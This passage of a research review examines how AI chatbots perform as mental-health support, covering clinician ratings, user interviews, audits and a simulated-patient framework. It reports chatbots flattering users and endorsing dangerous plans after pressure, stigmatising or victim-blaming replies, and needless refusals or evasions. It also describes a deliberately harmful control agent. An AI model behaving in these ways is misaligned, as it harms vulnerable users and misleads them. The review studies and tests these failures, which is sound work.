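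The yes-or-no tests are crude, since a therapist might reasonably want to hear more before contradicting someone who claims to be dead. However, the human therapists faced the same tests and usually passed. A bigger weakness is that each commercial chatbot answered only ten messages and each therapist saw only five of them. One of the researchers classified all the therapists' answers, and GPT-4o graded the language models' answers after the team checked its grading on a sample.

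Moore and colleagues also tested for stigma, a form of invalidation directed at a whole group of people. They gave models 72 short descriptions of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the rates were 43% and 79%, and no model was ever willing to have the person marry into the family. No model showed stigma towards people with everyday troubles.

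These percentages may be less bad than they sound. A 2018 survey put similar questions to 1,171 Americans, and GPT-4o showed less stigma than they did towards depression and about as much towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. Therapists should show less stigma than the public, but nobody put the questions to them. A language model also has no family, so it is unclear what its answer about someone marrying into its family predicts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not match behaviour, and a model that gives a stigmatising answer to a questionnaire could still reply decently to the person who drank last night.

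*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested more directly whether chatbots agree with users. Clark, a psychiatrist, played three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, companion apps and products sold as therapy. Each teenager asked the chatbots to support two bad ideas.

| Idea | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
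|---|---|
| A depressed girl stays in her room for a month and talks to no human | 9 |
| A boy with symptoms of mania drops out of school | 4 |
| The depressed girl joins her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| A 14-year-old boy dates a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| The same boy takes a knife to school | 1 |
| The boy with mania tries cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, though the breakdowns by idea and by chatbot both add up to 20. Either total is about a third. Nearly half of the endorsements were for the girl's plan to spend a month in her bedroom, which chatbots praised with words like "mature" and "bold". She had said that her urges to harm herself were weaker when she was alone, so the plan sounded like self-care. The chatbots were firm about drugs and explicit self-harm. They did worst when the danger was implied by context, such as the girl's withdrawal from everybody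 she knew, or by a euphemism. The three chatbots that endorsed "eternity" may not have recognized that it meant suicide.

The rate probably overstates how often a chatbot would support these ideas when a teenager first asks, because Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position. Several expressed concern at first and then agreed, though real teenagers can be persistent too. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the answers. Clark also assumed, without testing it, that any competent clinician would oppose all six ideas. That seems safe to assume for cocaine and the teacher, but less so for the month at home, where some therapists might negotiate something smaller instead of flatly refusing.

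### A chatbot that follows a protocol

The chatbots in Clark's test had no particular treatment to deliver. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (September 2026), Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues had GPT-4o deliver behavioural activation, which treats depression by helping people plan and carry out activities they are likely to find rewarding. Because this treatment has definite steps, clinicians can check whether a therapist or chatbot has delivered it properly.

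The researchers instructed GPT-4o to lead a single session in seven phases. They generated 48 sessions, with GPT-4o also playing the young patients. Ten clinicians, eight of them trainees, rated the sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The average rating was 4.03 out of 6, where 3 is satisfactory, and 13 of the 14 treatment components averaged a passing score. On separate scales, also out of 6, the clinicians gave 5.90 for the safety of the messages, 4.81 for validation and empathy, and 4.12 for rapport.

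This report is much more favorable than the Brown one, perhaps partly because the instructions addressed the known fault of lecturing by limiting each message to 30 words. Short messages also have a drawback, as the clinicians sometimes found the validation too brief or generic. They also thought the chatbot accepted whatever the patient proposed. When one patient suggested an evening nap as a rewarding activity, the chatbot added it to the plan without asking whether it was a good idea for someone with depression. In one of the two worst sessions, the patient kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each time and never returned to the treatment.

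Most of the simulated patients were far easier than that. The clinicians rated their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6 and criticised them for going along with nearly everything. The high safety score means little, because no patient mentioned suicidal thoughts in any session, even though the researchers had written such thoughts into the severe cases. When another therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, agreement was only moderate.

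No human therapist delivered the same session for comparison. Kuhlmeier and colleagues had based their chatbot on Cady, an earlier rule-based chatbot that uses a script to cover similar material. If the clinicians had also rated Cady, the study could have shown what the language model added. Without those ratings, it is unclear whether a score of 4.03 is well above what Cady would have received or no better.

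### What changes when clinicians don't know the source

The clinicians in the Brown study, the therapists who commented on ChatGPT and the raters of the behavioural activation chatbot all knew that they were judging a program. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, by Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), 54 psychologists and doctors rated replies without being told who had written them. The researchers wrote five messages from fictional patients with persistent physical symptoms, and experienced therapists and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered each one.

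The two sets of replies received similar ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, overall quality averaged 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists, and helpfulness averaged 3.85 for the model and 3.93 for the therapists. The model scored slightly higher for empathy, at 4.31 against 4.08. The replies were similar in length, whereas length was one of the main differences in Scholich's comparison.

Yet raters made the familiar complaints in their written comments. They described the model's replies as polished but generic, impersonal and disconnected from the patient's message, with sometimes excessive empathy and advice that didn't challenge the patient enough. They described the therapists' replies as untidy, but more personal and concrete. Only 30 of the 54 raters commented, and people may be more likely to comment when something annoys them. The blinding was also imperfect, since raters correctly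 identified 63% of the model's replies and 79% of the therapists'. Some may have looked for faults in a reply because they already suspected a program had written it.

A reply can be recognisably generic and still score 4 out of 5 for quality and above 4 for empathy. The usual rating scales may not capture this fault, in which case researchers who care about generic replies need to ask about them separately. A patient who receives such replies every week will probably mind them more than a clinician who reads five of them once.

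A newer model did much better against human therapists. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, took moments from recordings of real therapy and had GPT-5.2 write an alternative to what the therapist said. Eleven mental health professionals, who didn't know which was which, gave the model an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the therapists 3.52. The biggest gap was in collaboration (5.41 against 3.28), an area where the Brown clinicians had found the models poor.

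This comparison does not show that GPT-5.2 is a better therapist than the people it was compared with. The therapists were speaking aloud in sessions that lasted over an hour, where they could also use tone of voice and silence, and their replies averaged 30 words to the model's 84. A short remark that worked well in a session can look inattentive in a transcript. Kamber and colleagues make this point, and add that the model could build on the therapist's earlier replies. Lamm and colleagues, whose therapists wrote replies about as long as the model's, found a near tie. This suggests that length matters, but the two studies also used different models, so length may not be the whole explanation.

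### Which models the verdicts describe

Developers have since released successors to every model version listed here.

| Study | Models or products | Raters knew it was AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iftikhar and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, three GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Yes | None |
| Scholich | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Replika, Pi, Character.ai, Chai | Yes | 17 therapists |
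| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 2 and 3.1, five commercial chatbots | Yes | 16 therapists |
| Clark | Ten products, with no model versions given | Yes | None |
| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | None |
| Lamm and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | No | Written replies by 4 therapists |
| Kamber and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | No | Replies from recorded therapy |

The evidence can be much older than its publication date. The behavioural activation study appeared in September 2026, but its clinicians joined in August and September 2024 and read output from a model from that summer. GPT-5.2 is the newest model that clinicians rated in any of these studies.

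*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit from November, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. It has no clinicians' ratings of them, but it records how often each model advises people to consult a professional. GPT-3.5 did so in 93.0% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.6%, so this stock advice has barely declined in OpenAI's models. Other companies' models vary more, from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because the advice is right for a suicidal user. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used automated scoring to compare new models on mental-health conversations and found no clear difference between the leading ones' scores, although they differed in how often they refused to answer.

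The older judgments may therefore be too harsh on current systems. Some of the faults look easy to fix with instructions, as the 30-word limit fixed lecturing. Excessive agreement and generic warmth look harder to fix, since clinicians noticed them in both older and newer models, and even when the chatbot had a detailed protocol to follow. Only new ratings could show whether the latest models still have these two faults.

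None of the seven studies included a rule-based program, which makes even the counts hard to interpret. Scholich's clearest finding is that chatbots ask for too little detail. ELIZA asks for it constantly, and a program that asked for detail once per message would exceed the chatbots' average and perhaps the therapists'. If clinicians had rated ELIZA's replies alongside the others, their ratings would have shown whether they were rewarding curiosity about the user or just the presence of a question.

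## What users report and what deployed systems show

In interviews, surveys and diaries, many users report that a chatbot listened to them better than people had. Others describe refusals and canned replies that left them feeling worse, and some regular users complain that their chatbot agrees with them too much.

### People who keep coming back

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK for about an hour each. All had a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 16 of them used a chatbot for support at least once a day. Eleven valued being able to say things without being judged. One man told ChatGPT what he had held back from his therapist. Another called his therapist a "cold fish" and said that ChatGPT was friendlier. When one woman hesitated to type something that felt stupid, she would remind herself that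 "it's just AI". The clinicians in the Brown study objected to a program's sympathy because nobody is there to feel it, but the absence of a person is part of what attracts some of these users.

More users felt accepted than felt deeply understood. Eight of the 20 said chatbots lacked the depth of a relationship with a therapist, and one called the exchange "superficial". Another said she came away feeling neutral, never more positive. A man who was used to doctors starting with a questionnaire complained that ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind", which fits Scholich's count of how few questions chatbots asked.

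Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American users over six months. They interviewed all 18 at the start, and eight kept a diary for four weeks. These users also described relief from loneliness and judgement, but their main complaint was "glazing", their word for constant flattery and agreement, which is the opposite of dismissal. Many had given their chatbot standing written instructions to stop. "I kind of wish my chatbot would fight with me a little bit more," one said. Another thought that hers encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she could have moved on much faster. A third said that the chatbot's continual questions had made her "spiral worse", and that a later talk with a human therapist resolved the matter. The last two accounts sound a lot like co-rumination.

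Dismissal may be rare in these interviews partly because of who took part. Vecchione and colleagues recruited people who already used a chatbot for support at least once a week, and Purohit and Heuer also sought active users. Someone who felt dismissed once and never went back would not have qualified. Both studies also left out some of the people at greatest risk. The British study excluded anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the American study excluded anyone in acute distress.

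### Refusals, forced cheerfulness and repetition

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed only people whom a chatbot had already upset. The 283 respondents had experience of mental-health problems, and nearly all were recruited through a paid research panel in the United States. They described 290 usable episodes, 70% of them with ChatGPT.

Users felt dismissed by very different kinds of replies. One person asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem, which made the anxiety worse. Another described a problem with a friend, and the chatbot was so relentlessly optimistic that the problem seemed not to matter. A third wanted support with obsessive-compulsive disorder but received an explanation of its causes, and wrote, "It stigmatized me and made me feel very alone." That explanation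 may have been accurate and even well meant, and a list of forbidden phrases would not have caught it.

About half of the bad experiences interfered with daily activities. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases and up to a year or more in 8%. Only people who had had a bad experience could take part, so the survey can't show how common such experiences are among users.

People often complain that they wanted to talk to a chatbot and it gave them a crisis number. The accounts closest to this complaint are about refusals. One involves the person with anxiety, and another involves a man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who had built a romantic companion on ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew the model he was using, the companion began to answer him with "we can't talk about that right now", and he said the company had "lobotomized" her. He experienced the new limits as a loss, though they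 may have been good for him.

Yet some users welcome being referred to a professional. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees told a chatbot that she was really low, and it told her to call her family doctor. She found this "actually very helpful". Other interviewees wanted chatbots to have clearer ways of referring people to professionals in a crisis.

Whether a hotline number helps may depend on what the chatbot says with it. Chandra and colleagues also ran workshops with seven people who represented mental-health communities. The participants recommended that a chatbot first acknowledge the feeling, then ask what the person wants, and only then explain what it can't do and suggest other help. They also said that hotlines and doctors can be hard to reach, so a number alone may not help much. Their advice is not a finding, but it would be easy to test by giving the same number with and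 without an acknowledgement.

Repetition is a milder and better documented complaint. In Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues' *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 125 American adults with anxiety or depression tried a prototype for two weeks. The researchers worked for Spring Health, the company developing it. Many users said the chatbot validated their feelings, but many of the complaints were about how it did so. "It just kept asking the same questions and using the same exact language," said one. Another disliked that every reply began with their name.

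At first impression, about 40% of users gave neutral or negative ratings for feeling deeply understood, and about 65% gave such ratings for how personal the replies were. Ratings of how personal the replies were got worse after a week. People who found the replies more personal at first also tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.29), while feeling heard and validated had no significant association with improvement. The correlation is weak, and people who were already recovering may have given more generous ratings. Still, it is another reason to ask about generic replies separately.

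### The BBC's test of Woebot and Wysa

In the best-known case of a stock reply going wrong, BBC journalist Geoff White tested two mental-health apps, Woebot and Wysa, in December 2018 by sending them messages as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Both apps relied on prewritten replies, and Woebot had done well in a small randomised trial the year before.

According to the BBC, Woebot responded to a child's report of rape by saying that it was sorry, then adding that the message showed "how much you care about connection" and that this was "really kind of beautiful". The reply would suit someone upset about a quarrel with a friend, and the program had probably misclassified the message as something similar. ELIZA's templates fail in the same way, but they mostly repeat the user's words. Woebot's writers had scripted a warm, positive interpretation, so the child received a compliment.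 Although the reply begins with sympathy and contains nothing hostile, it implies that what is happening to the child is not an emergency.

The case study in *2.3.1 Safety* describes how neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. England's Children's Commissioner said the apps were not currently "fit for purpose" for children. The parenting site HerFamily reports that another of the BBC's messages, from a user who was making themselves throw up to lose weight, drew the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!" Britain's National Health Service had previously recommended Wysa.

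Woebot's makers told the BBC that they had updated it to recognise the phrases in the test and had added a check that users were over 18. Wysa's makers said that their app could already deal with some cases of coerced sex and that they were updating it to handle others. They promised better handling of eating disorders in an upgrade the following year, and they kept the app open to teenagers. Adding the tested phrases is the obvious fix for a rule-based program, but it is limited because other children will describe the same problems in different words.

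White's test involved a handful of messages and no real child, so it gives no failure rate. It does show that products already on the market could mishandle a plain statement of abuse. Programs that compose their own replies can fail too. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study with simulated teenagers. Unlike Woebot, one chatbot in that study answered an account of sexual assault by blaming the victim outright: "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention."

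Woebot closed on 30 June 2025, a date that HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced in April. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of satisfying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Darcy also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). The 2018 test does not seem to have been the reason for the closure.

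Wysa is still running and has about 6 million users. In May 2026 *AI Mental Health Apps*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families, rated it an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Testers posing as 13-year-olds found that the app celebrated behaviours typical of eating disorders, which is worse than replying "Sounds like a lot going on!" Wysa's makers had promised more than seven years earlier to handle eating disorders better.

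### 20,000 conversations with Ash

A chatbot's maker has access to all of its users' real conversations, while a journalist testing it can send only a few messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, an app that runs on a language model trained for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research.

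The audit measured whether users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm received crisis resources, such as the number of the American suicide lifeline. Ash's chatbot may include these in its reply, and a separate classifier that monitors users' messages may display them in a banner. The researchers ran an automated grader on each conversation four times to flag any possible risk. Psychologists then read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed.

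| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, missed by the classifier | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Of those, risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of those, no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 | 3 |

(September has more flags partly because one flag in four readings was enough that month, while December required three.)

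All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user had woken up wanting to cut and later wrote in feedback that "after talking with her I felt much better and the urge went away." The audit counts this conversation as a failure because Ash gave no crisis number. Had Ash given one, it would count as a success even if the user had wanted to talk and closed the app in disgust. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text. The banner is a sensible solution because it keeps the number on the screen while the chatbot continues the conversation, but the audit did not measure how users felt about it.

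Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but many of the 800 flagged conversations contained no real risk. Among the 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a confirmed risk, the rate was nearly 4%.

Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to check whether the grader was missing risky ones. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that failures affect at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of the users at risk got no crisis resources. The larger audit makes a rate that high unlikely if the grader finds most of the risky conversations, but the evidence that it does comes from the same six conversations.

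Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash's underlying model with six general-purpose models on four published sets of test prompts. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the sets, so those sets no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. On a third, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash's model gave harmful answers 6% of the time, while the other models did so between 17% and 52% of the time.

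Ash's caution looks less attractive in the fourth set, which consisted of 30 questions about suicide. It rarely answered directly, which is right for questions about methods. But when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. A less direct reply might ask what prompted the question, which some people would welcome, while others would feel they had asked for help and been put off. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern could reflect indiscriminate avoidance.

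Real conversations contain things that test writers would be unlikely to invent. One user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close it was. The classifier missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot decoded them and gave crisis resources. Even so, the study can't show whether simulated tests make chatbots look safer or more dangerous than they are, because the tests scored the content of a bare model's answers, while the audit scored whether the finished product supplied crisis resources. The audit also covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and outsiders can't check it because the transcripts are private.

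### Those who left, and those who might have recovered anyway

Most of this evidence comes from people who completed the studies. Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, gave 24 young Australians four weeks with MYLO, a chatbot that picks prewritten questions to help users explore a problem. Only the 13 who stayed to the end gave interviews. They reported both benefits and limitations, and said they had expected something more like ChatGPT. Their distress about their problems fell substantially. The other 11 may have left because they got bored, felt better, or found the questions frustrating. The researchers sent them an optional survey about bad events, but it is hard to get answers from people who have dropped out.

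Paying participants can keep dissatisfied users in a study. Spring Health paid its testers $50 for each week in which they used the prototype for an hour, and 95% remained in the study after two weeks, although fewer than half said they liked interacting with it. This may be why there were so many complaints about repetition. Outside a study, many of those testers would probably have deleted the app, and a survey of the remaining users would have found higher satisfaction.

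The testers' depression scores fell by 1.3 points on a 24-point scale, but there was no comparison group. People tend to join such studies when they feel bad, and some would have felt better two weeks later anyway. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better mental and physical health and functioned better at work. But people chose whether to use the app, and those who were well enough to keep up a new habit may have been healthier from the start. Some of the inactive group may also have tried Ash once and disliked it.

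Chatbots also replace different things for different people. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees turned to ChatGPT during a family conflict because she faced a wait of four months or more for professional help and had nobody to talk to. Another had friends but did not want to lean on them. If the chatbot had dismissed the first woman, she would have been roughly where she started, but also insulted. The second interviewee might have called a friend instead, which could have gone better or worse.

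## Testing chatbots on simulated patients: how the harmful control is built

Researchers can't compare a good chatbot, a bad chatbot and a booklet by trying all three on the same person, because the first would change the person before the second began. A simulated patient can start from the same point each time, and it can be exposed to an abusive therapist without anyone getting hurt. Steenstra and colleagues used both advantages to compare chatbots as therapists for alcohol use disorder, the clinical name for drinking that someone can't control despite the damage it does.

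The study argues that people who play patients can't replace simulated ones. Clark could show that chatbots endorsed bad ideas, but a psychiatrist playing a troubled teenager won't leave school because a chatbot approved of the idea. A simulated patient doesn't suffer either, but it carries a record of its mental state from one message to the next, which the study uses to simulate what happens to the patient afterwards.

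### Five steps behind every reply

Each simulated patient ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose it for its reasoning ability and because they could adjust its safety filters to allow talk of suicide and drug use. They gave the model a description of a person and ten scores for that person's psychological states, each from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Whenever the therapist sent a message, the model wrote four steps of private reasoning before replying.

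In the researchers' example, the patient believes that they are beyond help, and the therapist suggests giving up alcohol completely.

1. Appraisal. The model interprets the message in the light of the patient's beliefs, wishes and intentions, and the conversation so far. Here the patient sees an impossible demand that guarantees failure.
2. State update. The model revises the ten scores. Hopelessness rises from 4 to 5.
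3. Belief formation. The model writes a short explanation of the change: "Therapist ignored my struggle."
4. Emotion regulation. The model picks a goal and a way of coping. This patient wants to stay in control and does so by intellectualising. Other patients might change the subject, vent or hide what they feel.
5. Reply. The therapist receives only the result, which begins "Easier said than done".

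The therapist in this example said nothing openly dismissive, and another patient might have taken the same suggestion as a sign that the therapist had confidence in them. The design therefore suits a harm like invalidation, which depends partly on who receives the message. However, the explanation in step 3 may not be what caused the score to change, because the same model changes the score first and then writes a plausible reason for it.

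### Ten states and a simulated week

The tracked states build on SimPatient, an earlier system from the same group in which simulated patients also had internal states that changed during a conversation. The clinicians Steenstra and Bickmore interviewed stressed how much people differ, so the resulting taxonomy compares each person with their own baseline. It suggests that a shift of more than one point on a ten-point scale could deserve attention. The 2026 study sets no such threshold, because a temporary rise in hopelessness may be part of useful therapy, but it does link each state to bad outcomes that might follow.

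| State | Linked outcomes |
|---|---|
| Hopelessness | Suicidal thoughts, attempts and death; self-injury; dropout; neglected duties; worse relationships |
| Feeling like a burden to others | Suicidal thoughts, attempts and death |
| Feeling cut off from others | Suicidal thoughts, attempts and death; worse relationships |
| Negative core beliefs, such as "I am worthless" | Self-injury; shame; worse relationships |
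| Ability to tolerate distress | Self-injury, when low |
| Craving for alcohol | Relapse; efforts to obtain alcohol |
| Preoccupation with drinking | Relapse; efforts to obtain alcohol |
| Ambivalence about change | Dropout |
| Motivation | Dropout, when low |
| Confidence in staying sober | Dropout, when low |

The ten states do not include feeling dismissed or unheard. A stock reply affects the scores only if the model rates the patient as more hopeless, less motivated or worse in some other listed way because of it. The scores would not distinguish a patient who merely found the therapist bland from one who felt understood, at least until the questionnaires at the end of the session.

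Clinicians had told Steenstra and Bickmore that some harm appears only later, when clients think back over a session. The 2026 study therefore simulates the week after each session. A language model receives the patient's description, current scores and transcripts. It writes a journal entry about the next seven days, updates the scores and selects any adverse outcomes that seem plausible. It also records how much the patient blames the therapist, the treatment in general, themselves or outside circumstances. If the patient drops out or dies, the sessions stop.

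A "relapse" in this study is thus an event that a language model generated as a likely part of a story. Language models are trained on many stories in which cruelty leads to ruin, so they may well produce a terrible week after a terrible session whether or not real drinkers would react that way.

### What the study measures

| Measure | When | What it covers | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|---|
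| Progress | Before each session | Substance use, self-care, relationships, material resources and outlook on life | A model playing the patient |
| Therapeutic alliance | After each session | A 36-item and a 4-item questionnaire on the bond and on agreement about goals and tasks | A model playing the patient |
| Fidelity | After each session | How closely the therapist followed motivational interviewing | A model acting as grader |
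| Crises | During each session | Danger to self or others, or a severe mental breakdown, and the therapist's response | Two models acting as graders |
| Adverse outcomes | In the simulated week | The outcomes linked to the ten states | A model playing the patient |

The study measures patients' progress before each session, so the first measurement comes before the therapist has written anything. The measure therefore provides no information about a therapist whose patients never return after the first session.

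For crises, the first grader looks for danger in the patient's messages. The second checks whether the therapist asked about the danger, tried to reduce it, recommended emergency services and alerted a human supervisor. Steenstra and colleagues tested the first grader on 40 Reddit posts, 30 of which described a crisis, and it classified 93% correctly. It raised no false alarms on the ten harmless posts but labelled three of the ten posts about psychosis or similar breakdowns as "no crisis", so the counts of such breakdowns may be too low. These results contradict the researchers' description of its errors as a slight tendency towards false alarms.

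### Six conditions

| Condition | What the patient meets | Instructions from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model | Only a limit on message length |
| Character.AI | The "Psychologist" character on a companion platform | None described |
| ChatGPT MI | The same GPT-5 chat model | Motivational interviewing, plus the crisis steps |
| Gemini MI | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same as for ChatGPT MI |
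| Harmful AI | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Clinical guidelines in reverse |
| Booklet | *Rethinking Drinking*, from a US government institute | Not applicable |

The first two are plain chatbots, which the researchers tested roughly as the public uses them. The Psychologist character had already taken part in more than 91 million conversations. Only the longer ChatGPT prompt teaches a counselling method and lists what to do in a crisis. If the two versions of ChatGPT handle crises differently, the crisis instructions are the obvious explanation, and the counselling method may not have contributed.

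Steenstra and colleagues built the harmful control by inverting published guidance on treating alcohol problems. Under that guidance, therapists should show empathy, strengthen patients' belief that they can change, and avoid stigmatising language. The researchers instructed the harmful agent to withhold empathy, provoke shame, and treat drinking as a permanent character defect.

Reversing the guidelines gives the researchers a principled reason to call the agent harmful. It also almost guarantees a low fidelity score, because the agent is instructed to avoid much of what earns points under the scoring manual. That is fine for a manipulation check, which only has to expose measures that don't work. But the agent is cold, shaming, stigmatising and discouraging at once. If its patients do worse, researchers can't tell which fault was responsible, or whether the measures would detect a single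 fault. A series of milder agents could answer that question, starting with one that is friendly but tells every patient not to be silly.

A generic agent would be another useful addition. Steenstra and colleagues name "simple rule-based systems that provide only generic reflections" as a possible baseline for their framework, but they did not run one. ELIZA would be easy to add, since the framework can test anything that takes in a patient's message and returns a reply. ELIZA would also be a harder test of the measures than an abusive agent, because its replies are generic but not hostile.

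The researchers cut the booklet into pieces to match the length of a session and the number of turns, and the model playing the patient generates the patient's private thoughts about each piece. Alliance, fidelity and crisis response don't apply to a booklet, so it can be compared with the chatbots only on progress, crises and adverse outcomes. A real person might skim the whole booklet in ten minutes or never read it, but the simulated patient has to react to every piece and gets no reply, which may be a gloomier experience than ordinary reading.

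### Fifteen patients, thirty pairings

The simulated patients were based on an analysis that sorted 1,484 Americans with alcohol dependence into five types. Steenstra and colleagues created 15 personas, three for each type: one who sees no need to change, one who is considering it, and one who has already begun.

A language model gives different replies each time, so the researchers ran some personas more than once in each condition, with more runs for more common patient types. The three personas of the most common type, young adults, had three runs each. Those of the three types of intermediate frequency had two each, and those of the rarest type, the chronically and severely ill, had one. This made 30 patient-therapist pairings per condition, or 180 in all. The researchers planned four weekly sessions for each pairing, with up to 48 messages from each side, although patients could end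 a session early. Of the 720 planned sessions, 369 took place.

Matching the population makes sense for estimating how an average drinker would fare, but less sense for a safety test. The chronically ill have the most other disorders and the most trouble coping, yet each therapist met only three of them. Many of the 30 pairings are also repeat runs of the same persona, so if a persona is unrealistic, running it three times repeats the mistake.

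### Are the patients credible?

Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people with some knowledge of treating addiction, six professionals and three graduate students, to rate the simulations. Each read three or four first sessions along with the patient's description, private reasoning, journal entry and any adverse outcomes. The average rating for realism was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 is neutral. The raters were most convinced by the journals and adverse outcomes (4.27) and least convinced that the patient could pass for a real one (3.47).

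Their comments explain the mixture. One rater said the patient was just like one of their own clients, down to the age. Another found it logical that a patient walked out on a hostile therapist. But raters also said that one patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie", that some sessions turned into arguments about metaphors between two AIs "stuck in a loop", and that a patient who had supposedly begun to change sounded hopeless.

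A score of 3.77 is respectable, but the raters knew that the patients were simulated and had no real transcripts for comparison. They had also read each patient's description, so they could have given a patient a high score for matching it. Individual transcripts also cannot show whether reactions occur at a realistic rate. One clinician called a suicide attempt after a harmful session "very realistic", and it may have been, but such attempts could still be far more common in the simulation than in life.

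In the second check, each of the 15 simulated patients completed standard clinical questionnaires covering 26 characteristics, and the researchers compared the answers with what they had assigned. The agreement appears strong. Assigned hopelessness correlated at 0.97 with scores on an established hopelessness scale, and the weakest correlation among the ten states was 0.61, for negative core beliefs.

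This check is partly circular, because the prompt contained the assigned values. A model that has read that its character's hopelessness is 4 out of 5 will agree with gloomy statements about the future. Several of the perfect agreements were for facts such as the patient's name and age. The result shows that the model can translate a number into questionnaire answers, which is necessary, but not that a therapist's remark would change the number as it would change a person's feelings.

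The simulated patients had one weakness on the questionnaires. Their depression scores were in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.87) but often in the wrong severity category. Agreement on the category was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*The Average Patient* (2026) suggests a reason. It compared 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real people who had answered the same questionnaires. When told to play someone with mild depression, the models typically scored 12 on a form where mild means 5 to 9. Among real people with high scores, roughly half to 60% had all of the first eight symptoms on the form, while the models' answers included all eight at least 99% of the time. The simulated patients hardly ever slept well or ate normally, though real people with serious depression may do either.

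Each model's simulated patients were also too alike. Forms from two real people with the same total differed 3 to 8.6 times as much as two forms from the same model. A clinician who reads one transcript at a time can't notice this, because each patient seems plausible alone. The fault isn't inherent in acting. Students offered money to fake the after-effects of an injury left out symptoms about as often as students who really had been injured.

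Most of these simulated patients had only a one-line description, while the personas in the alcohol study were much richer. In *The Average Patient*, two published sets of richer personas helped but still produced too little variety. Using a real person's symptoms worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews. The alcohol study's 15 simulated drinkers may therefore represent fewer distinct patients than their descriptions suggest. They may also start out sicker than intended, which would raise the number of adverse outcomes in every condition.

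The harmful control and the simulated patients ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raises another problem. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on similar technology may respond to each other more readily than people would. They point out that some conversations did not go smoothly, with patients demanding to know whether the therapist was a robot. Still, a patient simulated by the same model may be more likely to pick up on the harmful therapist's style and deteriorate as expected. Running the harmful instructions on ChatGPT as well would test this. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro good instructions would also help, because none of the other therapists used that model, so the harmful agent differs from them in more than its instructions.

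### Patients who cooperate too readily

Several teams reported in 2026 that simulated clients are too easy to treat. Such clients make an AI therapist look better than it is. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes clients who reveal painful secrets at once, accept every new way of seeing their problems and resolve the main one within a single session.

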